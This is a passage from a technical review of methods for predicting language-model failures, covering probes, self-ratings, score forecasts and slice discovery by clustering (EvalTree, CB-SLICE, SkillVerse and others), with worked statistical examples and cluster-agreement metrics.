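Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe prompts by the abilities and knowledge they may require instead of by their embeddings. They wrote 18 scales for these requirements, and an automated procedure rates each prompt on every scale. A tax question and a chemistry question share little vocabulary, so their embeddings may be far apart. But both may require specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning, so a predictor based on these ratings can use a model's failure on one to help predict its performance on the other.

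In tests with 15 language models and 63 tasks, predictors based on these ratings did better than predictors based on embeddings or on a fine-tuned language model, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This supports the view that Pacchiardi and colleagues' features were part of the problem. However, people chose the scales, and a predictor that uses only these ratings cannot account for a cause of failure that none of the scales measures.

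### Reading the model before it answers

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer. As it does so, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a success predictor that uses one of these lists as its features. Because it needs only activations from the prompt, an operator can use it before spending compute on an answer.

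In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on maths and programming problems. For each model, they tried different layers and several positions at the end of the prompt, and kept the combination that worked best on validation data. The table shows the AUC for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with three settings for how long it reasons. Success means that the most common of five answers was right. The last three columns show results for a small neural network that also used activations, a predictor that used only the words of the prompt, and one that used only its length.

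| Reasoning | Success rate on maths (%) | Linear probe | Neural network | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe's predictions got worse as the model reasoned for longer and solved more problems, plausibly because more of what decides the outcome then happens after the probe is applied. Lugoloobi and colleagues interpret the neural network's 0.76 as a sign that the information is still there in a less accessible form.

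Both figures for the high setting are uncertain because they are averages over three test sets, one of which, the AIME 2025 competition, has only 30 questions. The model got 28 of them right, so if the three sets count equally, a third of each average depends on how the predictor ranked two failures. Better evidence for the decline comes from a separate set of competition problems with 2,975 test questions. On those problems, the rank correlation between the probe's forecasts and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one, and the neural network did worse than the linear probe.

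The same problems have difficulty ratings based on school students' results. Probes predicted these human ratings, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, much more accurately than they predicted the model's own success rate. But the human ratings predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures less accurately than probes trained on its results did, and the gap between human difficulty and model difficulty grew as the model reasoned for longer.

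On programming problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B had an AUC of 0.91, but a predictor that used only the words in each problem reached 0.86. Most of the probe's performance therefore did not require the model's activations.

Even moderately accurate probes can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to estimate the chance of success on each problem, then weighed that against cost to choose among five options that differed in model or reasoning setting. On the MATH collection, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting and cost about 70% less.

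These results cover only the kinds of problem the probes were trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test, for example, whether a probe trained on maths works on programming. They describe a 2025 study by Cencerrado and colleagues, which derived a direction in a model's activations from its successes and failures and used it to predict success on new questions. The predictions were good on factual questions, but the AUC on school maths problems was only about 0.6 to 0.7.

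### Asking the model

An operator can ask a language model how likely its answer is to be right. This self-assessment needs no training data, but the estimates tend to be too optimistic. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether other questions give better estimates. They gave 12 models 38 tasks from eight areas, including coding, science and translation. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10, including its confidence, the effort the task took and its ability to do it.

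Ratings of effort and ability generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best rating for each model beat confidence by about 10 AUC points for proprietary models and 8 for open ones. This comparison favors the best rating, which was chosen from seven after the results were known and so could never do worse than confidence. But effort also added information when Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined it with confidence, and effort ratings were less over-optimistic than confidence ratings. They leave open whether such ratings reflect any real self-monitoring.

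Effort was usually the best signal for tasks that need reasoning, while confidence and ability were more often best for tasks that need recall. Failures were also easier to predict on recall tasks, which fits Cencerrado and colleagues' better results on factual questions.

A rating given after the answer can stop a bad answer from reaching the user, but it can't save the computation used to produce it. In a further test on the harder tasks, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let six models decline to answer, and in some versions told them to consider their confidence, effort or ability first. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on the questions it answered.

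| Model | Must answer | May decline | Considers confidence | Considers effort | Considers all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
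| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Considering effort instead of confidence raised Claude's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer by four points and DeepSeek's by one. It changed the other four models' accuracy by less than a point in either direction. Even in Claude's best case, more than half of its answers were wrong. A model can also raise this accuracy by answering very few questions, so the figures are hard to compare without knowing how often each model declined.

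### Tasks on the same data

Before predicting success on single prompts, an operator may want to know whether a model suits a task at all. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* gives reason to doubt that she can find out by testing the model on a related task for which she has answers. The researchers used 31 tables of data on subjects such as health, finance and transport. They described each row to a language model in words, left out one column and asked the model to predict it. Leaving out different columns produced 316 tasks.

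GPT-4o-mini's median AUC on the 31 original tasks was 0.72, and many tables contained both a task above 0.9 and a task below 0.5. Of the variance in AUC, 81% was between tasks on the same table and the rest was between tables. For example, a model might use a health survey to predict well who has diabetes but predict who has insurance no better than chance. The model's average performance on a table's other columns was also a poor predictor of its performance on the column of interest.

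Some columns are hard for any method, so the researchers divided the model's AUC by that of a conventional program trained on labelled rows. The share of variance between tables then rose to 53%. So GPT-4o-mini seems better at some subjects than others, relative to what is possible. But an operator needs to know how well the model will actually do, and the subject is a weak guide to that.

When models rated their own skill from a description of the task, the ratings correlated somewhat with actual performance for GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models studied, but little or not at all for the others. The amount that a model's predicted probabilities varied from row to row was a better predictor. A model that gives nearly everyone the same probability can't, for example, separate people with diabetes from those without it. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of these probabilities accounted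 for 60% of the variation in AUC across the original tasks, compared with 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. There were clear exceptions, because a model's probabilities can vary widely and still be wrong.

This signal requires only unlabelled rows, and it generalised to unfamiliar data to some extent. The researchers trained a program to forecast the AUC from the full distribution of probabilities, and its forecasts still tended to rise with the true values on tables it had not seen. But high AUCs went with probabilities close to 0 or 1 for GPT-4o-mini and with a broad spread for Llama, so a rule learned from one model may not suit another.

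### Forecasts from a written description

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, studied how to forecast benchmark scores before the test questions are written. They collected 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers and wrote descriptions of each task and test procedure that left out the dataset's name and any scores. Other language models then forecast each score from the description, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the average absolute error in points.

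| Forecaster | Results from 2023–2024 | Results from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The average score, every time | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Nearest neighbours by embedding | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5's forecasts were clearly more accurate than using the average score as every forecast, which is a demanding baseline because Park and colleagues calculated the average from the test results. Forecasts based on similar descriptions were barely more accurate than the baseline. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students made 140 forecasts with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 points for the baseline on the same items.

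GPT-5 might have seen some of these results in its training data, but memory probably doesn't explain most of its success. Its error was about the same for 2025 results, published after its training data ends, as for older ones. Among the 2025 results, the error was 15.1 points for new datasets and 14.7 for established ones. Park and colleagues also had GPT-5 forecast 79 results from papers that had just appeared, with an error of 15.0 points. Novelty worsened predictions much less here than in the study by Pacchiardi and colleagues, although forecasting a benchmark score is a different problem from telling easy prompts from hard ones.

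Two differences may explain why the result also seems to conflict with the poor self-ratings on tabular tasks. GPT-5 was forecasting the scores of other, older models, and the benchmarks varied in ways that a description reveals. When Park and colleagues changed only the number of answer options in 50 descriptions, from 2 up to 20, the forecasts fell by 15.6 points on average. A drop is sensible because a random guess is right half the time with two options and 5% of the time with 20. But in about a third of the 100 largest errors, the forecast stayed too close to what guessing would achieve.

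An average error of nearly 15 points makes the forecasts too imprecise for deciding whether a system meets a threshold, since a forecast of 80 leaves both 65 and 95 quite plausible. The forecasts were more useful for ordering two parts of the same benchmark by difficulty, which could help a researcher decide what to build first. Forecasting from real proposals may be harder, because Park and colleagues took their descriptions from finished papers, and researchers who have already seen low scores may describe a task in ways that suggest it is difficult.

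### Ranges for a predicted score

A summary or a long answer can partly succeed, so a forecaster may want to predict a score between 0 and 1 with a range around it. Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, tested this on 11 datasets, including summaries, translations and computer code. Their predictor needs the model's output as well as the prompt. In the best version, Llama 3.2 writes three answers to each prompt, and a program measures how well they agree. A regression model then uses this agreement to predict a score and a 95% range.

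The root-mean-square error averaged 0.14 but varied widely with the type of score. It was 0.36 for whether calls to software functions were correct and 0.02 for the fluency of summaries. The low error for fluency is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because nearly all summaries had similar fluency scores and the forecasts correlated little with the differences. Asking a language model to forecast the score directly, with a few scored examples in its prompt, gave a larger average error of 0.22 to 0.23.

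95% ranges should contain about 95% of the true scores over many prompts like those used to fit the ranges. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, the best version's ranges contained only about 79%, so true scores fell outside them about four times as often as an operator relying on them would expect. Ranges based on the model's stated confidence contained only 6% to 16% of true scores.

These ranges failed on prompts drawn from the same datasets as the training examples. The regression method was largely the cause, since another method improved coverage, though it worsened other measures. Conformal prediction can correct this fault on such prompts, but its guarantee no longer holds when the prompts change. If the model gives the same wrong answer three times to a new kind of question, the program will measure high agreement and the range will be too high.

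Hsu and colleagues say that about 16 scored examples are enough to train their predictor. Its average error was 0.17 with either four or 16 examples, and 0.14 with the full training data. In a prompt-based program, a language model applies one fixed instruction to every new input, and the developer can often score 16 outputs by hand, even for an unfamiliar kind of input. Those scores may be enough to estimate roughly how agreement relates to quality, but they are too few to measure the program's success rate precisely. If 12 of the 16 outputs are acceptable, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from 51% to 90%.

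### Benchmarks of predictability

*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for success predictors, scores each predictor together with the language model whose errors it forecasts. It measures what share of prompts the pair must reject to keep errors on the rest within a chosen tolerance. Suppose an operator accepts an error rate of at most 5%. Model A is right on 90% of prompts, but its predictor is no better than chance. Whichever prompts the predictor accepts, about 10% of the answers will be wrong, so the operator can't use model A. Model B is right on 80% of 1,000 prompts, but its predictor picks out 600 on which the model makes 30 errors, or 5%. The operator can use model B for those 600 and send the rest to a person.

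The operator has to set the rejection cut-off using prompts with known answers. Suppose users then send a new kind of prompt, on which model B is right 60% of the time and its predictor does no better than chance. If the predictor still accepts 600 in every 1,000, the rejection rate will look normal, but about 240 of the accepted answers will be wrong instead of 30.

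## Experiments that find weak spots by clustering prompts or traffic

A success predictor scores prompts one at a time, but a developer who wants to fix a model also needs to know what the failing prompts have in common. Slice discovery is the search for such groups. To define a slice formally, let the loss be a number for how bad an output is, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A group of inputs g is a slice if

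average loss on g − average loss on all inputs > ε,

where the developer chooses the threshold ε. For the first message sorter, complaints have an error rate of 30% and all messages together have 10%, so with ε at 10 points complaints are a slice. After the move to the new region, the overall error rate is 22.5%. The gap shrinks to 7.5 points and complaints stop being a slice, although the sorter handles them exactly as badly as before. Some methods avoid this by comparing each group with a fixed accuracy instead.

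The definition must also require a group's members to share something that a developer can recognise in a new input. Otherwise, she could group all of a model's past mistakes and get an average loss of 1, but learn nothing about the next prompt.

Most methods follow roughly the same procedure.

1. Turn each input into an embedding.
2. Cluster the embeddings.
3. Calculate the system's error rate in each cluster, using inputs with known answers.
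4. Describe the weakest clusters in words, usually by having a language model summarise their members.
5. Check the weak clusters on labelled inputs that played no part in the earlier steps.

### Clustering on inputs or on errors

Steps 1 and 2 can ignore the system's results, but the clusters then tend to follow topic. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of maths questions without a negation but only 45% of those with one, and a fifth of the questions on each topic contain a negation. Clustering the questions by meaning would probably separate algebra from geometry. Both clusters would have an accuracy of 85%, which would hide the problem with negations.

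Early slice finders searched through metadata, and later ones used learned embeddings. Domino, a 2022 method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, embeds images with CLIP and clusters them with an objective that also favours grouping similar mispredictions. It then describes each cluster with phrases whose CLIP embeddings lie close to it.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared Domino with several other methods on image collections with known weak groups, such as land birds photographed over water. For each known group, they took the discovered cluster that matched it best and counted how many of that cluster's ten most typical images belonged to the group. The table shows the average share for five of the six methods.

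| Images | K-means | Spotlight | GEORGE | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Celebrity portraits | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Pairs of digits | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

K-means, which uses only the embeddings, did very badly. Spotlight looks for dense regions with a high loss but did no better, so using the errors is not enough by itself. GEORGE clusters the images within each class and did well only on cats and dogs. Judging a method by ten typical images can also make it look better than it is. On the bird photographs, only 17% of all the images in Domino's matched clusters belonged to the known group, compared with 70% for CB-SLICE.

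CB-SLICE works only with a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts concepts named by people, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the label from those concepts. The method picks the concepts that most affect the label on misclassified images and clusters those images by how strongly the model predicted each concept. One cluster contained land birds that the model had misclassified as water birds. The model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. Background alone could not explain the errors, because the model correctly classified roughly 80% of land birds over water.

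The concept lists in these tests included the features behind the known weak groups, such as background and hair colour. In a real application, someone would have to think of the cause before the method could find it. CB-SLICE also clusters only misclassified images, so its clusters do not show how often the model fails on similar images.

In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also object that, for language models, clustering on prompts alone groups failures by subject and mixes up different causes. They have a language model compare each wrong answer with the right one and describe the error. They then embed the prompt and the error description together. To find where a cluster's failures stop, they pair cases at its edge with the most similar prompts that the tested model answered correctly. A language model uses these contrasts to describe the weakness.

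Their program writes its own test questions. It either looks for a new topic or varies an earlier question, favoring questions that it has rarely varied or whose variants the model has often failed. In searches that started from a general-knowledge benchmark, GPT-4o-mini failed 65% of the questions. This figure doesn't predict the model's error rate with users, because the search focuses on areas where it has already found failures.

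If clusters are built only from inputs, an operator can assign a new prompt to one as soon as it arrives. Clusters based partly on errors are harder to use for forecasting, because she doesn't yet know whether the model will answer the prompt correctly. She needs a description of the weakness that she can check against the prompt alone.

### EvalTree, step by step

*EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) clusters prompts using embeddings that represent the skill each prompt requires, without using the model's errors. The method builds a tree in four stages.

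1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each prompt with a reference answer and writes a phrase for the skill needed, without mentioning the prompt's specific content.
2. An embedding model computes an embedding of each phrase.
3. K-means divides all the prompts into clusters, then divides each cluster again, and so on down to single prompts.
4. Working upwards from the single prompts, GPT-4o mini describes each cluster by summarising the descriptions of the clusters inside it.

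At each division in stage 3, the program tries every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest silhouette score. The silhouette score of a clustering is the average of its prompts' scores. A prompt's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A prompt with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, and a prompt closer to another cluster than to its own gets a negative score. If no clustering has a positive score, the program stops dividing that group.

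The program uses the model's errors only after it has built the tree. The developer chooses an accuracy threshold τ, and the program works down from the top. At each node, or group of prompts, it runs a binomial test to calculate how likely so few right answers would be if the true accuracy were τ. If that probability is below 5%, the node counts as low-accuracy. The program reports a node as a weakness if it is low-accuracy and has at least five prompts, and every child with at least 20 prompts is low-accuracy too. Otherwise it moves on to the node's children.

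Zeng and colleagues explain the condition on children with an algebra example. The table adds invented numbers and a τ of 60% to their example.

| Node | Prompts | Right answers | Accuracy (%) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 100 | 50 | 50 | yes |
| Child: the four basic operations | 40 | 28 | 70 | no |
| Child: abstract algebra | 60 | 22 | 37 | yes |

The model scores significantly below 60% on algebra as a whole, but it does well on the basic operations. The program therefore moves down a level instead of reporting all of algebra, and can report abstract algebra, where the model does poorly.

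In the tree for GPT-4o mini on MATH, a collection of competition problems, the model's accuracy is 75.1% at the node for calculating combinations and arrangements and 49.1% at the node for analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry. A single score for the whole benchmark would not show this 26-point gap.

### The worst of 200 clusters

A cluster can look weak purely by chance, and this happens more often as a developer examines more clusters. Suppose she divides 10,000 prompts into 200 clusters of 50, and the model's true accuracy is 80% in every cluster, so none is actually weak. The standard error for 50 prompts is 5.7 points, and the lowest of the 200 scores will typically be about 64%. The usual 95% interval for that cluster runs from 51% to 77%, which excludes the true value. The interval assumes the cluster was chosen before anyone saw its score, but she chose this one because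 it scored lowest.

A binomial test at the 5% level still flags some clusters by chance. With τ at 80%, it flags a cluster of 50 inputs if the cluster scores 68% or less, which happens 3.1% of the time when the true accuracy is 80%. Among 200 such clusters, the test will flag about six, and a language model will probably write a plausible description of each.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A cluster must then be significant at the 0.025% level, which requires a score of 56% or less. Another option is to collect 50 new labelled prompts for each cluster that passed the first test and repeat the test on those. The last column of the table shows how often each rule would find a weak cluster whose true accuracy is 60%.

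| Rule | Score needed | False alarms expected among 200 clusters | Chance of finding a real weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 68% or less | 6.2 | 90% |
| Bonferroni correction | 56% or less | 0.02 | 33% |
| Test at 5%, repeated on new prompts | 68% or less, twice | 0.19 | 82% |

The correction removes nearly all the false alarms but also misses two out of three real weaknesses. The repeated test misses far fewer, but needs about 300 labelled prompts in addition to the original 10,000. It also gives an unbiased estimate of how weak the cluster is, because nobody chose the cluster for its score on the new prompts. For example, a false alarm that scored 64% the first time will score about 80% on average the second time.

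EvalTree tests many nodes without correcting for the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the 5% level therefore doesn't hold for the tree as a whole, and suggest allowing for this when choosing τ. That could work in the example. With τ at 70%, a cluster needs a score of 58% or less to pass, and the chance that any of the 200 will do so is about 6%. But the developer would have to work out how far to lower τ for her own tree. The condition on children offers some protection in large nodes, because several groups have to do badly at once, but none in small ones. With τ at 50%, a node of five prompts passes if the model gets all five wrong, which happens 3% of the time when the true accuracy is 50%.

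### How EvalTree did in tests

The results on new prompts therefore matter more than the tests within the tree. Zeng and colleagues built each tree from part of a benchmark and checked it on the rest. For MATH, they used 4,000 problems to build the tree and 1,000 to check it. They placed each new problem by starting at the top of the tree and repeatedly moving to the child with the nearest centre until they reached the bottom. Accuracy on new problems that landed in weak nodes was generally below τ and generally fell as they lowered τ, a pattern that would not appear if the weak nodes were chance findings.

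Zeng and colleagues also built a tree from MATH and tested it on college mathematics, and built another from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and tested it on two other sets of user prompts. Performance was again lower on prompts that fell under the weak nodes. This is some evidence that a weakness found in one collection carries over to a similar one, although neither test involved a new kind of task. Placing a prompt in the tree requires a reference answer, because the skill annotation depends on it. Where a benchmark had no worked solutions, the researchers used GPT-4o mini's answers and accepted that some would be wrong.

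EvalTree compares its method with two others, TextDiff and QualEval. In TextDiff, a language model is given 50 prompts that the tested model failed and 50 that it answered well, and lists 20 possible weaknesses. In QualEval, a language model draws up a flat list of 20 skills and assigns each prompt to two of them. With both methods, the developer then keeps the ones with the lowest scores. On held-out prompts from MATH and WildChat, accuracy was consistently lower on the weaknesses EvalTree reported than on those from the other two methods, which means EvalTree had found weaker spots. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much in language-model use with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about eight times as much with QualEval.

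Held-out prompts show whether a reported weakness is real, but not whether the method missed others. To check for missed weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues wrote ten skill descriptions for each benchmark, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, and simulated a model that was bad at exactly those skills. The simulated model had a 70% chance of solving a problem that involved none of them, and each one a problem involved multiplied that chance by 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5. With a factor of 0.4, the model had a 28% chance of solving a problem that involved one of the skills and an 11% chance if it involved two.

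They scored each method by F1, treating the planted weaknesses as the right answers. For most list lengths between 1 and 20, EvalTree's F1 was higher than the best F1 that either of the other two methods reached at any length. The other methods scored lower mainly because their descriptions were too broad. For the weakness with Vieta's formulas, EvalTree's description matched almost exactly, while TextDiff's was "the properties of polynomials and their roots", which also covers many problems that the simulated model could solve.

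However, the planted weaknesses suited EvalTree. Each was a skill that a short phrase can describe, and the same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote EvalTree's skill phrases and decided which problems involved each planted weakness. A real model may fail because a prompt is long or oddly formatted, and a tree of skills would spread those failures over many nodes.

Low scores in a node can also come from how answers are judged. Zeng and colleagues built a tree for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. At a node about ethical and inclusive communication, two small models ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the prompts there were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. GPT-4's low ranking at that node reflected a disagreement about what a good answer is rather than a lack of skill.

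For the WildChat tree, a language model judged which of two models' answers was better. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the binomial test counted the two verdicts as separate trials. Verdicts on the same pair will often agree, so the test overstates the evidence. If they always agreed, the true standard error would be about 1.4 times the one the test uses.

### Clustering live conversations

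Public collections of prompts may differ from what a company's own users send. Clio, an internal system that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, groups real conversations and aims to preserve users' privacy. It uses Claude, the company's language model, to build trees of conversations by attributes such as topic. Zeng and colleagues consider Clio among the work closest to their own, but note that its source code and important implementation details are not public.

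A tree of this kind shows what people use a model for and how often. It doesn't by itself measure errors, since nobody has graded the answers, and a topic's size doesn't show how often the model fails on it. If 30% of conversations are about coding and the model fails in 5% of them, coding adds 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. If 0.5% are about tax appeals and the model fails in half of them, they add only 0.25 points, even though the model is ten times as likely to fail in a conversation about a tax appeal as in one about coding.

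Once someone has graded a sample from each group, the operator can use the proportions to forecast accuracy, reweighting the group scores whenever the mix of traffic changes. The method is the same as with news and chat texts, and so is the risk that accuracy within a group changes too. Any privacy rule that hides groups with few users will also hide some of the unusual requests on which a model is most likely to be untested.

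### Predicting weaknesses on untested tasks

In *SKILLVERSE*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to predict weaknesses on kinds of task that were not in their data. They first had a language model criticise two models' answers to the same prompts. They split each critique into single judgments, such as that a model failed to identify cities in Eastern Europe, and clustered the judgments by the task they mention. A model's score on a cluster is the share of its judgments there that are favourable. The clusters matched human ratings of task similarity fairly well, but the scores depend on the critic. When Tian and colleagues repeated 1,000 critiques with a second language model, the two critics' results correlated at 0.65.

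They then gave GPT-4o the scores of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and asked it to suggest 50 new tasks on which that model might do badly. They kept the more practical half, collected 150 prompts for each task and measured the results. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o suggest tasks from a list of skills without the scores.

| Suggested with the scores | Success (%) | Suggested without the scores | Success (%) |
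|---|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid words by logical rules | 14.8 | Hide a message in a text | 62.2 |
| Avoid words with a given sound | 27.1 | Write dialogue with a speech impediment | 70.4 |
| Write riddles that build on each other | 46.0 | Write a poem whose rhyming words form a phrase | 96.6 |
| Construct a three-part argument | 50.6 | Present two opposing opinions | 98.2 |
| Switch between languages | 60.7 | Write a story that breaks physical laws | 100.0 |

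Gemini's average success rate was 55% on the tasks suggested with the scores and 77% on those suggested without them. The paper's abstract describes this as predicting weaknesses "with a 55% success rate", which is easy to misread because the 55% is how often Gemini succeeded on the tasks. A lower figure would mean better predictions.

This is one of the few experiments that made forecasts about new kinds of task and then checked them. The scores clearly helped, because GPT-4o had the same general knowledge in both conditions. But the forecasts named tasks without estimating how badly Gemini would do on them, and its actual success rate ranged from 15% to 61% on the five tasks in the table. Forecasts like these are useful for deciding what to test next, but they can't replace testing.

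In a second experiment, GPT-4o suggested tasks on which a larger model might do worse than a smaller one from the same family. The larger models were on average only 0.5% better on tasks it suggested with the scores, compared with 10.6% on tasks it suggested without them. The tasks suggested with the scores included formatting a bibliography and inserting links into a document, so an operator who upgrades to a bigger model has reason to retest strict formatting.

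### Comparing two models word by word

An operator choosing between two models wants to know where they differ. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) searched for such differences in single words and their contexts, using about 80 million words of web pages, code, books and academic papers. For each word, they combined an embedding of the word in its context with the probabilities that the two models assigned to it. They gave the two probabilities extra weight so that the embedding's 768 numbers would not outweigh them.

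They trained a sparse autoencoder instead of clustering. This is a network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a few of 3,000 features. A word can have several features, whereas k-means puts it in exactly one cluster. They kept the features whose typical words got a clearly higher probability from one model, and had a language model label those features.

The base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters predicts this text better overall than its chat version, with a perplexity of 9.9 compared with 13.9. But the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two, including conversational phrases and common grammatical constructions. A model that is worse on average can therefore be better in many contexts. However, a model that gives the next word a higher probability doesn't necessarily give a better answer, and groups such as tabs in narrative text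 are of little use to someone choosing a model for customer service.

Tjuatja and Neubig also tested whether their features predict what models write. They picked eight strings that Llama or OLMo, another open model, had predicted better than the other, and counted them in 500 texts written freely by each model. Six of the eight were significantly more frequent, at the 5% level, in texts by the model that had predicted them better. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average, so the features carry over to generated text to some extent. Three of the six would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction: tabs, commas and "https".

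### Slices for testing an updated system

A developer who changes a system would like to rerun only the tests that the change is likely to affect. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find slices of tests that help with this, for systems that repair software faults. Within a slice, the old version should succeed on nearly all the tests or fail on nearly all of them, so that a few tests can represent the rest. Each test is described by how the system behaved while working on it, such as how much it switched between exploring the code, editing it and checking the result. An evolutionary search then repeatedly varies and selects candidate slices to find ones whose tests are similar in behaviour and consistent in outcome.

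The slices were more consistent in outcome than clusters from two standard algorithms, and about as similar in behaviour or more so. The greater consistency is expected, because only the search optimises for it directly. The ranking of slices after a change to the system is a better test, because it depends on results that the search didn't use. Muse and colleagues run a few tests from each slice on the new version and use the change in behaviour to estimate which slices the system now handles worse. Their ranking beat a random order on every dataset and at every testing budget. But a random order is easy to beat, and one of the behavioural measures compares the system's repair with the one developers eventually accepted, which doesn't exist for a new fault.

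### Asking people about a few examples

All the methods so far leave the grouping to an algorithm. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) adds a limited number of labels from a person. The person starts with a few examples of a slice, which are used to train a small classifier to recognise others. The person then labels the example whose classification is least certain as belonging to the slice or not, and the cycle repeats.

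They simulated this with online comments that people had already labelled, and used Llama 3.1 to represent the text. One slice was the comments labelled "disagree". With 250 of the 12,504 available labels, the best of several set-ups recognised members of this slice with 85.8% accuracy on new comments. A simpler classifier with the same text representation reached only 81.0% with 3,500 labels. Accuracy also depends on how common the slice is. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, a classifier that always predicted "no" would score 80%.

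The simpler classifier recognised comments about women or Christians accurately after a few hundred labels, but it hardly improved on "disagree" and "sad" with fewer than 1,000. Those two categories describe a reaction, which people can have to any subject, so their comments don't share words the way comments about Christians do. The experiment began with slices that people had already defined, so it measured how many labels a program needs to learn a known category. It did not test whether a program can discover a category or whether a model does worse on it.

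## How clusters found by algorithms differ from human categories

In the experiment on online comments, a program needed far fewer labels to recognise comments about Christians than comments that people had labelled "sad". A clustering algorithm gets no labels, so its groups may match categories like "about Christians" but miss categories like "sad". To check this, researchers cluster inputs that people have already categorised and measure how closely the two groupings agree.

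### Purity and the adjusted Rand index

*Purity* is the share of inputs whose human category is the most common one in their cluster. Suppose an algorithm divides five medical and five legal texts into two clusters. One has four medical texts and one legal text, and the other has one medical text and four legal texts. Eight of the ten texts match the most common category in their cluster, so purity is 80%.

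The *adjusted Rand index* looks at pairs of inputs and corrects for chance. Let C be the number of pairs that share a cluster, K the number that share a category, S the number that share both, and N the number of all pairs. Random grouping would give S an average of E = C × K/N, and

index = (S − E) / (½(C + K) − E).

The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only as often as expected by chance. Here C and K are both 20, N is 45 and S is 12, so E is 8.9 and the index is (12 − 8.9)/(20 − 8.9) = 0.28. The next table shows what happens when the algorithm makes more clusters from the same ten texts.

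| Clusters | Purity (%) | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as above | 80 | 0.28 |
| Four: the two odd texts get their own clusters | 100 | 0.63 |
| Ten: every text is alone | 100 | 0.00 |

Splitting a cluster can never lower purity, which is the share of texts that belong to the most common category in their cluster. Purity stays the same if every part has the same most common category as the original cluster, and rises if any part has a different one. If every text is its own cluster, purity is 100% even though the algorithm has grouped nothing. Purity also can't fall below the largest category's share of the texts, which is 20% for five categories of equal size.

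### Sentences from five sources

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, measured the purity of clusters of 10,000 English sentences. They took 2,000 sentences each from film and television subtitles, European Medicines Agency documents, European Union legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals and interface text. They embedded each sentence with several language models and clustered the embeddings with a Gaussian mixture, which gives each sentence a probability of belonging to each cluster. The table shows purity in percent.

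| Source of the embedding | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 15 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic model | 24.3 | 26.7 | 30.8 |
| Word2vec | 53.7 | 68.1 | 73.4 |
| GPT-2 | 70.3 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.6 | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| BERT-base | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.4 |

The algorithm received no source labels, so 87.7% with five clusters is a close match. Purity mostly rises along each row, as expected. GPT-2's purity falls at the end because the algorithm fits 15 new clusters instead of splitting the previous ten.

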